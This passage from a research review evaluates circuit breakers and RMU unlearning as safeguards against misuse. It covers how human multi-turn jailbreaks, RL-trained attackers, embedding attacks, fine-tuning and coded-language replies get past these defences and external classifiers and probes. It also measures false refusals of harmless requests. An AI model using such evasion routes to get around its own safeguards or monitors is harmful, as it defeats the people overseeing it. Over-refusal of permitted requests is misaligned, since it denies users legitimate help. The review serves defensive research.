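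The classifier in *HarmBench* can err in the opposite direction. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) instruct it not to count very short instances of the requested behaviour. That makes sense for most harms, but a reply that gives away one crucial fact and then collapses may count as a success for the defence. They tested whether classifiers could handle unusual replies using harmless paragraphs, harmful text about something else, and refusals that turned into compliance. None of these resembles a harmful answer that decays into noise.

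Judges differ on how harmful a reply must be to count as a successful attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters used a five-point scale on which partial compliance, including incomplete instructions, scored 3 and counted as harmful. By that standard, a procedure that broke off halfway could count as a success. The cut-off has a large effect even on ordinary replies. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that, on one judge's five-point scale, the attack success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Replies that break down partway seem especially likely to get middle scores.

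The order of the text may matter too. *MetaBreak* (2025) suggests that the widely used judge SORRY-Bench gives too much weight to the end of a reply, so it could miss harmful text followed by gibberish. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text reversed the verdicts of general language models used as judges between 57% and 100% of the time. The added text was fluent, so gibberish might have a different effect, but the reversals show that these judges don't assess the harmful passage alone.

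Error rates from one set of replies also don't carry over well to another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that a classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of harmful replies. Wan and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with one person's labels for 1,040 replies and found that it missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks and wrongly counted 6 other replies as successful. Many of the misses were fake news or fake reviews, so they probably have little to do with incoherence. Neither model in the comparison had circuit breakers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that several judges were barely better than chance on replies that another judge had already flagged. It didn't test circuit breakers either, but notes that their incoherent output could make judging even less reliable.

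Zou and colleagues checked the classifier's verdicts on their RR models by hand but give no error counts. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies that HarmBench's classifier had marked as harmless and found that 3 were harmful. In a random check of other replies from the two RR models, they found one false alarm. This suggests that the classifier makes RR look somewhat better than it is, but the sample is so small that the true rate of misses could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The replies also came from an unusually strong attack, and Schwinn and Geisler don't say whether the three misses were partly corrupted.

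Judges can also mistake confident text for useful text. A judge that checked only for compliance would count the RMU model's fluent but wrong answers as successful attacks, even though the attacker learned nothing from them.

### Measuring the delay directly

*NExT-Guard* (2026), a study of external monitors, suggests a better way to measure how much harmful text appears before a safeguard acts. Human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 replies, and the paper compares the position of the first unsafe token with the point where each monitor intervened. Two of the monitors tended to stop replies before anything unsafe had appeared, which the paper links to keywords.

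For RR, researchers would need to locate three positions in each reply: the first usable harmful token, the first token whose activations depart from the original model's on the same text, and the point where the text stops making sense. The leakage is the usable content between the first harmful token and the breakdown. They should report it in tokens as well as percentages, because 10% of a long reply can be longer than an entire short one. They should also separately count replies that never break down, since leaving those out would understate the average delay.

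Researchers could test whether the request or the reply triggers the corruption by feeding the model the same harmful replies after a harmless request. If the activations still diverged at the same token, the reply alone would be enough to trigger it. Bullwinkel and colleagues already have readings for every token of the final reply in each of their five conversations, but they published the share of tokens that looked harmful rather than their positions.

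## Corruption and refusal on harmless requests

RMU and RR tend to fail differently on harmless requests. An RMU model gives corrupted answers to harmless questions related to its forget set, such as the one about protecting oneself from bacteria. An RR model more often refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it refuses in normal English. Ordinary benchmarks can miss both failures because few of their questions are close to a dangerous subject or resemble a harmful request.

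### One hazardous term in an unrelated question

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2" (the virus that causes Covid-19), a frequent term in RMU's forget set. They left out 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the virus might have been a defensible answer.

This change should make the questions easier, because one of the wrong options is now obvious. Ruling it out raises a guesser's score from 25% to 33%. The original Zephyr-7B generally improved, but the RMU version's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. These are presumably percentage points, since Thaker and colleagues describe the result as near random, and the RMU model's usual score of about 57% would have to fall by 28 points to be near chance.

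Dang and colleagues ran the same kind of test and reported that RMU reduced Zephyr's accuracy by 19.0%. That is relative to the original model's accuracy on the altered questions, which was 59.8%, so the drop was about 11 points. It isn't clear why this is so much less than 28. Dang and colleagues trained their own RMU models, and their test may also have used different terms, since their sample question contains "SARS-CoV-19", which isn't the name of any virus.

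Most other methods did worse. Adaptive RMU lost 30.2% of the original's accuracy, and a variant that adds a random vector to the original activation lost 20.8%. Dang and colleagues also tested six methods related to NPO and DPO, which train the model's outputs instead of its activations. These lost about 43% on average, with individual losses from 27.8% to 58.4%.

Longer phrases lowered the RMU model's accuracy more than shorter ones. Dang and colleagues picked phrases that closely matched the documents they came from and planted them in MMLU questions. The model's accuracy was 52.7% with phrases of two tokens, 48.3% with four, 44.6% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. This suggests that the trigger responds more strongly as hazardous text accumulates. But the comparison doesn't include the original model, and a long, irrelevant answer option might distract that model a little too.

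### Adding noise to the retain activations

Dang and colleagues propose a remedy called random noise augmentation. At every training step, it adds fresh random noise δ to the frozen original's activations on harmless text, so RMU's retain term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \, \bigl\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x) - \bigl(h_{\text{old}}(x) + \delta\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu I)$$

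If the original activation on a harmless token is (1, 2), the target might be (1.1, 1.9) at one step and (0.8, 2.1) at the next. Varying the target is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances in its activations, such as those that a single hazardous word causes in a harmless question.

On Zephyr, the noise recovered 34.2% of the accuracy RMU had lost to the hazardous term, or about 4 of the 11 points. It recovered over 80% for adaptive RMU and for the variant that adds a random vector. The table shows RMU's results on two other models, in percent.

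| | MMLU | MMLU with the hazardous term | College biology | Computer security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 60.3 | 34.4 | 34.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU with noise | 60.2 | 47.3 | 60.4 | 33.0 |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 58.2 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| Mistral-7B, RMU with noise | 58.6 | 42.2 | 38.1 | 46.0 |

Zephyr was evidently a mild case. When one answer option contained the term, RMU's version of Mistral scored 27.2%, less than it would have by ruling out that option and guessing among the rest. It also scored exactly at chance in college biology without any planted term, although its MMLU average looked good. Llama's 60.4% shows that ordinary RMU had lowered its score in that subject by at least 25 points, since noise can't teach a model biology.

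The formula gives no obvious reason for the improvement. Averaged over the noise, the retain term equals

$$\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \nu d$$

where d is the number of entries in each vector. The second part is a constant, so on average the noise doesn't change the activations that training aims for. Any benefit has to come from the less regular path that training takes to get there. One possibility is that the irregular steps simply weaken the unlearning. Llama's results fit this, since its WMDP accuracy rose from 31.4% to 34.6%. But Mistral's WMDP accuracy stayed at 31.7% while its accuracy on the altered questions rose by 15 points, so weaker unlearning can't be the whole explanation.

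Dang and colleagues also derive the approximate probability that the noise cancels the effect of a forget-token:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan k}{\pi}, \qquad k = \frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1 + s}$$

Here η is the variance of the disturbance that the term causes, and ν is the variance of the added noise. The ratio s is how sensitive the model's loss is to its activations with the term, divided by how sensitive it is without the term. If η = ν and s = 1, then k is ½ and the probability is about 35%. The probability can never exceed 50%. The derivation assumes that the trained model's activations are noisy, but the method adds noise only during training, so the result is a rough guide to the trained model's behavior.

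Adding noise also seems to help only in limited cases. Dang and colleagues tried ten noise levels and reported the best, but even that didn't help RMU against the longer phrases. With sixteen tokens, accuracy was 41.8% without noise and 41.4% with it. The models trained with noise also relearned hazardous knowledge faster, as we'd expect if the noise leaves that knowledge in place and only changes how easily the trigger fires.

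### Gaps in neighbouring knowledge

People are more likely to ask a harmless question about viruses than to put the name of a virus into a question about algebra. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested the released RMU version of Zephyr on harmless questions about biology. They extracted five keywords from each of 200 documents in the biology forget set and had a language model write 1,000 harmless questions about them. They discarded any question that the forget set itself might help to answer, which left 105.

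Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr averaged 7.8 and never got a 1. The RMU version averaged 4.5, and 45.7% of its answers got a 1, which usually meant that the answer was incomplete or gibberish. RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by only about one point.

Ko and colleagues then trained a second model to search for failures. It earned the highest reward when it wrote a valid question and the RMU model answered with gibberish. Of the 75 questions in the final set, 98.7% got the lowest grade. The search kept only questions that had already produced gibberish, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. The results show that an automated search can find such questions and that they vary somewhat. One asked how virology relates to other sciences, such as medicine and biochemistry.

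For RMU, the search mostly found failures on questions that resembled the first 105 in meaning. It could also have found failures in history or music, because it started from questions based on Wikipedia articles as well as questions near the forget set. Ko and colleagues suggest that the failures cluster near the first 105 because RMU targets a subject with specialised vocabulary.

Adding the failed questions to training may not solve the problem. Ko and colleagues tried this with another unlearning method, LLMU. Fine-tuning on the failed questions repaired the answers but brought back harmful replies to 90% of the prompts in the forget set. When they instead repeated the unlearning with the failed questions in the retain set, new failures appeared. The share of neighbouring questions with the lowest grade went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6% over three rounds. RMU might behave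 differently, since its retain term constrains activations directly.

### Refusals on OR-Bench and WildChat

Zou and colleagues found that RR barely lowered scores on MMLU and MT-Bench, but neither test contains many harmless requests that sound harmful. OR-Bench consists of such requests, which language models generated. *breaking circuit breakers* reports that RR raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on a sample of them from 4% to 38.5%.

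A participant in the discussion of this result objected that the RR model refuses far less than Claude 3 Opus on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. WildChat may also be closer to RR's retain set, which includes ordinary conversations. tbenthompson then ran five models on the OR-Bench sample and on 200 random English WildChat prompts that the dataset labels as non-toxic. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

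| | OR-Bench | WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 38.5 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.5 |

On WildChat, the increase from 5.5% to 9% is a change from 11 refusals to 18 out of 200, which could easily be chance. RR's low refusal rate relative to Claude also doesn't show that RR recognises harm more precisely. tbenthompson read the prompts that at least one model had refused and found that most of the WildChat refusals had little to do with danger. For example, Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, and GPT-4o, which labelled the replies, sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal.

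The WildChat result is fairly good evidence that RR leaves a chatbot useful for ordinary people, but the OR-Bench result counts against the claim that RR's trigger singles out harmful content. The two results are compatible. If one in ten WildChat prompts resembled those in OR-Bench and RR affected only those, a rise of 34.5 points on OR-Bench would add about 3.5 points on WildChat, which is what tbenthompson measured. But a nurse asking about overdoses, or a novelist writing about a murder, might often send requests like those in OR-Bench and so be affected more than most users.

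### Why most firings could be false alarms

Even a modest rate of false alarms matters when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that a model receives 10,000 requests and that 1% of them are harmful. These figures are invented, as are the error rates: the trigger catches 95% of the harmful requests and hits 9% of the harmless ones. It then fires correctly on 95 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly on 891 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The share of firings that are correct is

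$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.09} = \frac{95}{986} \approx 9.6\%$$

So about one firing in ten is correct. Catching every harmful request would raise this only to 10.1%, because harmless requests would still cause 891 firings. Cutting the false alarm rate from 9% to 1% would raise it to 49%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, only 1% of firings would be correct at the original error rates.

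A defence can be useful even if only a small share of its firings are correct, because a needless refusal may do little harm and a successful attack may do much more. What happens after the trigger fires also matters. An operator can send the conversations that an external monitor flags to a second, slower check, whereas a built-in trigger corrupts the answer before any such check can happen.

### Drawing the boundary more exactly

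Some requests can't be clearly classified as harmless or harmful. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which could also be used as a biological weapon. The benchmark inserts many different hazardous terms into harmless questions, sometimes into several answer options at once, and also combines a harmless question with a hazardous one. Existing unlearning methods did much worse on it than on the original benchmarks, and simple methods often matched or beat newer ones.

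The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers often build forget and retain sets with almost nothing in common, which makes unlearning look better than it is. Thaker and colleagues found an example in an early version of ECO, the system with a separate detector. The evaluation software put a header with the subject's name before each question. Many harmless subjects had the word "college" in their names, and the detector had learned to rely on it. Without the header, it classified only 37% of the questions correctly. At least in that version, ECO's unchanged MMLU score is little evidence of how precisely a detector can recognise hazardous questions.

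Training on pairs of requests that differ only in what makes one harmful can sharpen the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a request for a factual account of a political event with a request for propaganda about the same event. Adding such pairs sharply reduced false refusals near the boundary, while refusals of harmful requests stayed high. This method trains refusals rather than circuit breakers, but a detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also depended on its harmless training examples. After training on plainly harmful requests, the detector fired on 78% of harmless prompts that sounded provocative and were framed as jailbreaks. When such prompts were added to the harmless training examples, it fired on none of them and still caught every harmful prompt in the test.

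Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, applied this idea to RR. They argue that RR fails on borderline requests, such as a question about how methamphetamine harms the body, because the model represents them much like harmful ones. They added 500 borderline requests with helpful answers to the retain set. They also added a third loss, which pushes the activations of refusals away from those of borderline requests:

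$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \text{ReLU}\!\left( \frac{h_{\text{new}}(\text{refusal}) \cdot h_{\text{old}}(\text{borderline})}{\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{refusal}) \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{old}}(\text{borderline}) \rVert} \right)$$

This loss acts on refusals because, according to Lu and colleagues, training moves most harmful activations to where the refusals are. If refusals are far from borderline requests, the harmful activations should end up far from those requests too. The loss works against the retain term, which penalizes moving refusals from where they were, so training has to balance the two.

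The table shows how each addition affected Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. ActorAttack spreads a harmful request over several turns, and XSTest is a test similar to OR-Bench. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Attack success (ActorAttack) | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| RR on single harmful requests | 63.0 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| … and on harmful conversations | 15.5 | 20.4 | 34.0 |
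| … with borderline requests in the retain set | 15.5 | 18.0 | 6.3 |
| … and with the separation loss | 17.5 | 10.4 | 5.3 |

RR trained on single requests caused few extra refusals in this model but gave little protection against the attack. Adding harmful conversations to the training data produced both the protection and most of the wrongful refusals. A plausible reason is that the early turns of such a conversation look harmless, so a trigger that learns to fire on them will also fire on other harmless text. That can't be the only reason, since the RR model in *breaking circuit breakers* refused 38.5% of OR-Bench requests without that extra data.

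The improvement on OR-Bench somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Lu and colleagues drew their 500 borderline requests from the same source as that benchmark, although they removed overlaps with the test. XSTest is a fairer test because people wrote its questions by hand. On XSTest, the borderline requests alone helped little, and the separation loss accounted for most of the gain. The full method reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals on XSTest from 23.6% to 8.4%, close to the original model's 6.8%, with no loss of protection against ActorAttack. On PHTest, another set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the model trained with the full method still refused about twice as often as the original (28.7% against 13.7%).

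When Lu and colleagues added more borderline data, wrongful refusals fell further, but attacks succeeded much more often. *NeuroArmor* (2026) steers borderline requests towards a helpful reading while the model runs, and most of its remaining false alarms were on the hardest part of OR-Bench. Better training data can move and smooth the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but some requests on either side are probably too alike for these models to separate.

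### Whether over-triggering is evidence for a detector

If these methods removed harmful knowledge, we would also expect some damage to related knowledge. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that also read images, defines the resulting gaps as collateral damage from imprecise removal. The low scores in virology, college biology and computer security are therefore compatible with either removing knowledge or detecting harmful content and corrupting activations.

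The errors on questions with a planted term are much better evidence. Losing facts about a virus shouldn't affect a model's answer to an unrelated question, so the RMU models' errors suggest that the term itself triggers them, which fits the comparison between unlearning and a backdoor.

This argument has a gap, because a model that no longer recognised the term might be more likely to choose it than the original model was. Researchers could test this by planting an equally obscure but harmless term, such as the name of a rare mineral. If the RMU model's accuracy held up, unfamiliarity wouldn't be the problem. They could also check which options the model chooses. Errors spread over all three wrong options would suggest corruption, while errors concentrated on the planted term would suggest that the model no longer recognises it.

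Thaker and colleagues compared methods other than RMU with a model that had never seen the data to be forgotten. They used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and asked about two authors in one prompt, one to forget and one to keep. The model that had never seen the first author's data made up an answer about that author and answered correctly about the other. A model trained to refuse questions about the first author refused the whole prompt. ECO also tended to treat both questions alike. Gradient ascent, which makes the forget text less likely, was less affected by combining the questions, but it had already damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it was meant to keep. Confusion between two unrelated questions in one prompt is thus a sign that a method sorts prompts into two kinds. Nobody seems to have run this test on RMU, but planting a term in an MMLU question is a similar test.

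These tests show that a term can trigger errors, but not how it causes them. NPO and DPO don't steer activations toward a random target, yet related methods did worse than RMU when the planted term was present. We therefore need other evidence to link the errors to corrupted activations. The gibberish that Ko and colleagues found is some evidence, since a model that had only lost some facts about virology could still write a fluent sentence about what virology is. Directional ablation could provide more. If removing RMU's noise restored accuracy in virology and on the altered questions, then corruption had caused those losses too. Any remaining loss might mean that knowledge was actually removed, or that the ablation itself damaged the model.

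For RR, wrongful refusals are weaker evidence. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights behind harmful replies, their models also refused too often, although they had learned no new trigger. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model can refuse a request that it represents as harmless. More fluent refusals could therefore mean that RR made the model readier to refuse without changing what it represents as harmful.

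Researchers could help settle this by running OR-Bench requests through Llama-3-8B with and without RR, giving both models the same helpful answer to continue, and comparing their activations token by token. If RR changed the direction of the activations on the requests that the RR model wrongly refuses, but not on the rest, the same trigger would cause both the refusals and the corruption. If the direction didn't change on either group, RR would have changed the model's readiness to refuse in some other way.

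## Whether interruption is enough to prevent misuse

A safeguard against misuse has to keep harmful output from reaching the user, which it can do without erasing any knowledge. If a model always stops before it outputs anything useful, a user learns no more from it than from a model that never had the knowledge. On this view, the tests that recover facts from RMU models are testing for erasure, which a misuse safeguard doesn't need.

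Zou and colleagues argue that adversarial training removes particular vulnerabilities and input filters reduce a model's exposure to attacks, while circuit breakers remove the hazard itself, the model's ability to produce harmful output. A model could know a great deal about viruses and still lack this ability if no one can extract that knowledge.

The argument holds only if the interruption works in every conversation an attacker can set up and the attacker can't switch it off. Whether that's true depends on whether the attacker can only send messages, or can also have the provider fine-tune the model or download the weights. When the interruption fails, the model gives a real answer unless the capability itself has been removed.

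RMU's authors replied to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* by pointing to differences in how much access attackers have to a model. One of them explained that the RMU paper had mostly considered models served through an API, where customers can fine-tune a model on their own data and the provider can apply RMU afterwards, so they had tested RMU only with probes and an automated search for jailbreak text. The same author thought "circuit breaking" might describe the method better than "unlearning". A later comment pointed out that the RMU paper had acknowledged the method's weakness against attackers with access to the weights and included an experiment demonstrating it.

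This is a fair answer to the objection that RMU fails against people who can edit the model. But renaming the method doesn't settle whether it is good enough for a model served through an API. If the protection comes from a trigger, anyone who avoids the trigger can still use the capability.

### When the attacker can only send messages

Someone using a chat product can't ablate a direction or retrain the model, so the surviving capability matters only if they can phrase a request in a way that doesn't set off the trigger. Automated attacks in 2024 suggested that such phrasings were rare for RR, but people found them fairly easily.

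Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers a chat window and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. The testers couldn't see inside the model or write the start of its reply. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and a second tester tried again if the first had only partly succeeded. A reply counted as a success only if the tester, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all agreed. The table shows success rates in percent against four defenses, all applied to Llama-3-8B.

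| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RR | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 70.4 |

Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations, and DERTA trains a model to refuse at later points in a reply. Cygnet, a model from the company Gray Swan, combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Cygnet's automated result comes from Zou and colleagues' own tests.

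RR resisted the human testers best, but they still got harmful answers to half the requests, taking an average of 13.9 minutes per success. The automated and human columns aren't directly comparable, because the automated attacks had one message each and the testers could send as many as time allowed. That difference probably explains much of the gap. Across the defenses, about 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn. This fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that after a gradual conversation, the RR model's internal representations of harmful replies resemble those of benign ones. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

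Li, Han and colleagues also trained an RMU version of Llama-3-8B and rewrote 43 WMDP biology questions so that the model had to answer in its own words. In 240 hours, the testers succeeded on 11 more of the 43 questions (25.6 percentage points) than the six automated attacks combined. The recovery experiments on Zephyr mostly used multiple-choice questions, but this result shows that an RMU model with unchanged weights can sometimes write out the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, so they probably did not supply the answers themselves.

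One tester reported that gibberish appeared only on certain terms, so different wording often avoided it. Another found that a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the reply mentioned disease. This comment appears under RR but refers to a virology model, so it may describe RMU. A single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, and the tester had to go back or start again. This slowed the work, but testers could also tell from the gibberish which words to avoid.

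A provider can make such trial and error harder. Cygnet's public chat page ended the conversation when its circuit breaker fired, while the API that the testers used let them continue. The table's 70.4% success rate counts only successes before the circuit breaker fired. Including later ones raises it to 77.5%, so ending the conversation would have prevented only a few of the successes. Suspending accounts that repeatedly set off the circuit breaker might prevent more, but the study set no limit on the number of messages and didn't test this.

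Automated attacks have since become more effective. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to twelve published defenses. Against circuit breakers, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the attacks. They succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried and checked the successes by hand. They deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so the result shows that circuit breakers can be beaten, but not how much effort a typical attacker would need.

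Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that fail on new attacks because they train on known ones. That doesn't fit RR very well, because RR trains on harmful replies rather than attacks. RR more likely fails because the context of a reply affects whether its trigger fires, so an attacker who can search enough contexts will find some in which it doesn't.

Reliable interruption would be enough to prevent misuse through chat, but RR's interruption isn't reliable. Because the model keeps the harmful capability, each failure is useful to the attacker.

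### When customers can fine-tune the model

Many providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data and then use it through an API. A safeguard applied before this fine-tuning may not last. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made the circuit breakers ineffective. A customer could therefore undo the protection by accident, and a provider that screened the training data for dangerous content would find none.

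RMU was meant for the opposite order, in which the provider applies it after the customer fine-tunes the model. The customer then can't train the corruption away and can only send the model messages. The risk from the capability that remains in the model again depends on how easily those messages can avoid triggering the corruption.

This order also has drawbacks. The provider has to apply the safeguard separately to every customer's model. RR trains quickly, so this takes little compute, but each model also needs testing. The standard retain set may not cover the customer's specialty. A hospital that had fine-tuned a model on clinical notes might get back one that breaks down when a note mentions an infection. And since fine-tuning can change how a model writes, a trigger trained on a forget set of ordinary text may miss harmful text in the style of the customer's model. Neither probes nor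 a jailbreak search on a standard model would reveal these problems.

### When the attacker has the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can look for the noise and delete it, or fine-tune the model until the corruption stops. Both methods work on RMU. With this level of access, nearly all the risk comes from the capability still being in the model, because the attacker can work on it for as long as necessary without a provider watching.

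Schwinn and Geisler tested RR with an attack that requires access to the model's weights. The attack directly optimises the vectors that represent the input, which can take values that no text would produce. Zou and colleagues had reported that this kind of attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler used a better search and raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also generated 20 replies to each request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful, the rate was 100% for both models.

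Judging 20 replies instead of one gives the judge more chances to make a mistake in the attacker's favour. But the one false alarm that Schwinn and Geisler found doesn't affect the result, because other replies to the same request did break the defense. The result is good evidence that RR leaves the ability to answer these requests in the weights. It is weaker evidence about chat products, because their users can't send arbitrary vectors. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for proprietary models and consider it relevant mostly to open ones. They also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't specific to RR.

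In the discussion of *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, one participant pointed to TAR, a method designed to survive tampering. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

### Stopping a reply from outside the model

A provider that keeps its weights private can interrupt harmful replies without changing the model. It can run a separate classifier on the text, or a probe on the model's activations, and stop the reply when the score gets too high. Laboratories now use both, and their reports give much more detail on added compute and false alarms than the research on RR does.

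Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that worked on more than five of them, with answers scoring at least half as well as an unguarded model's.

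| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

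In the last design, a linear probe scores the model's activations on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from a small language model. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. If the first design costs about as much as the 2025 system, the last one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. Its refusal rate of one in 2,000 includes any requests that were actually harmful, so the false alarm rate can be no higher.

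The robustness figures are less certain than they look. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last design and found one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. So the count alone doesn't establish that the last design is harder to break. The one vulnerability found in it didn't work on every one of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the paid programme found strategies that broke the third design generally, with substantial effort and automated tools.

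RR's results look much worse than these. In Zou and colleagues' own test on WildChat, RR raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. But RR covers every kind of harm, while Anthropic's classifiers cover a few kinds of weapon that ordinary users rarely ask about. The models are also very different, so this comparison can't show whether built-in or external detection works better.

The training of Anthropic's probe shows another difference from RR. The probe has to give a score at every token, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful reply may start with a perfectly ordinary sentence, and a standard loss would penalise the probe for scoring that sentence as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token a weight that depends on the probe's own score for it:

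$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t / \tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'} / \tau)}$$

Here z̄ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is a constant, set to 1. If an exchange had only two scores, −2 and 3, their weights would be about 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe would incur almost no penalty for treating the first part as harmless, as long as it recognised the second part as harmful. On a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises even one confident false alarm.

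RR has no equivalent. Its loss also covers the opening words of harmful examples, so RR may train the model to corrupt its activations on harmless text that starts the same way.

Google DeepMind's probes have clearer weaknesses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read only the prompt, so they can block a request but can't interrupt a reply. The probe chosen for further tests cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as a classifier. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.6% of plain attack requests, 26.3% of those that developed over several turns and 42.5% of those that another model had worked into a story.

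Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and this reduced the overall error below what either the probe or Gemini achieved alone. They still say that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt. Multi-turn requests were a weak point for their probe, as they are for RR, even though the two work quite differently once they detect something.

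*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Reflection AI, describes a more recent probe, a small network trained on the activations of a 501-billion-parameter model. The network keeps a running summary of the conversation, so its score for each token also depends on earlier messages. Its training data had separate labels for each request, action or explanation, which taught it to tell a harmful request from a harmless reply to that request.

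The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in long test sessions at a setting that flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions, many of which were deliberately difficult. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. With 64 users at once, it reduced the model's output speed by 4.8%, or by 0.6% when the probe ran on its own GPU.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against the model. Attackers had succeeded in 8.27% of all attempts. With the probe, only 0.56% of attempts would have succeeded without being flagged by the end of the reply. Most of the flags came before the answer started. At least one attack would have succeeded unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, compared with 77 goals where at least one attack succeeded without the probe. These attackers knew nothing about the probe and got no feedback from it, so this test was easier than the one circuit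 breakers failed in Nasr and colleagues' study.

Being outside the model doesn't make a detector robust. Nasr and colleagues attacked four external filters designed to catch malicious instructions hidden in documents and other data. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against the fourth. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a provider would normally hide, and at least three of the filters were small models. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem.

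### What changes when the detector is part of the weights

A built-in detector like RR takes no extra compute to run. It is also part of the weights, so it would still be in place if someone stole a closed model, while Anthropic's classifiers would remain on the company's servers. RR might stop a careless thief, though it would only briefly delay a determined one.

A built-in detector also has access to the model's activations, which may represent what a reply means even when its words are disguised. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers who had the model write in coded language could get past a classifier that read only the reply. (Two such attacks also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.) But a probe can read the same activations from outside the model, so this access isn't a reason to change the weights.

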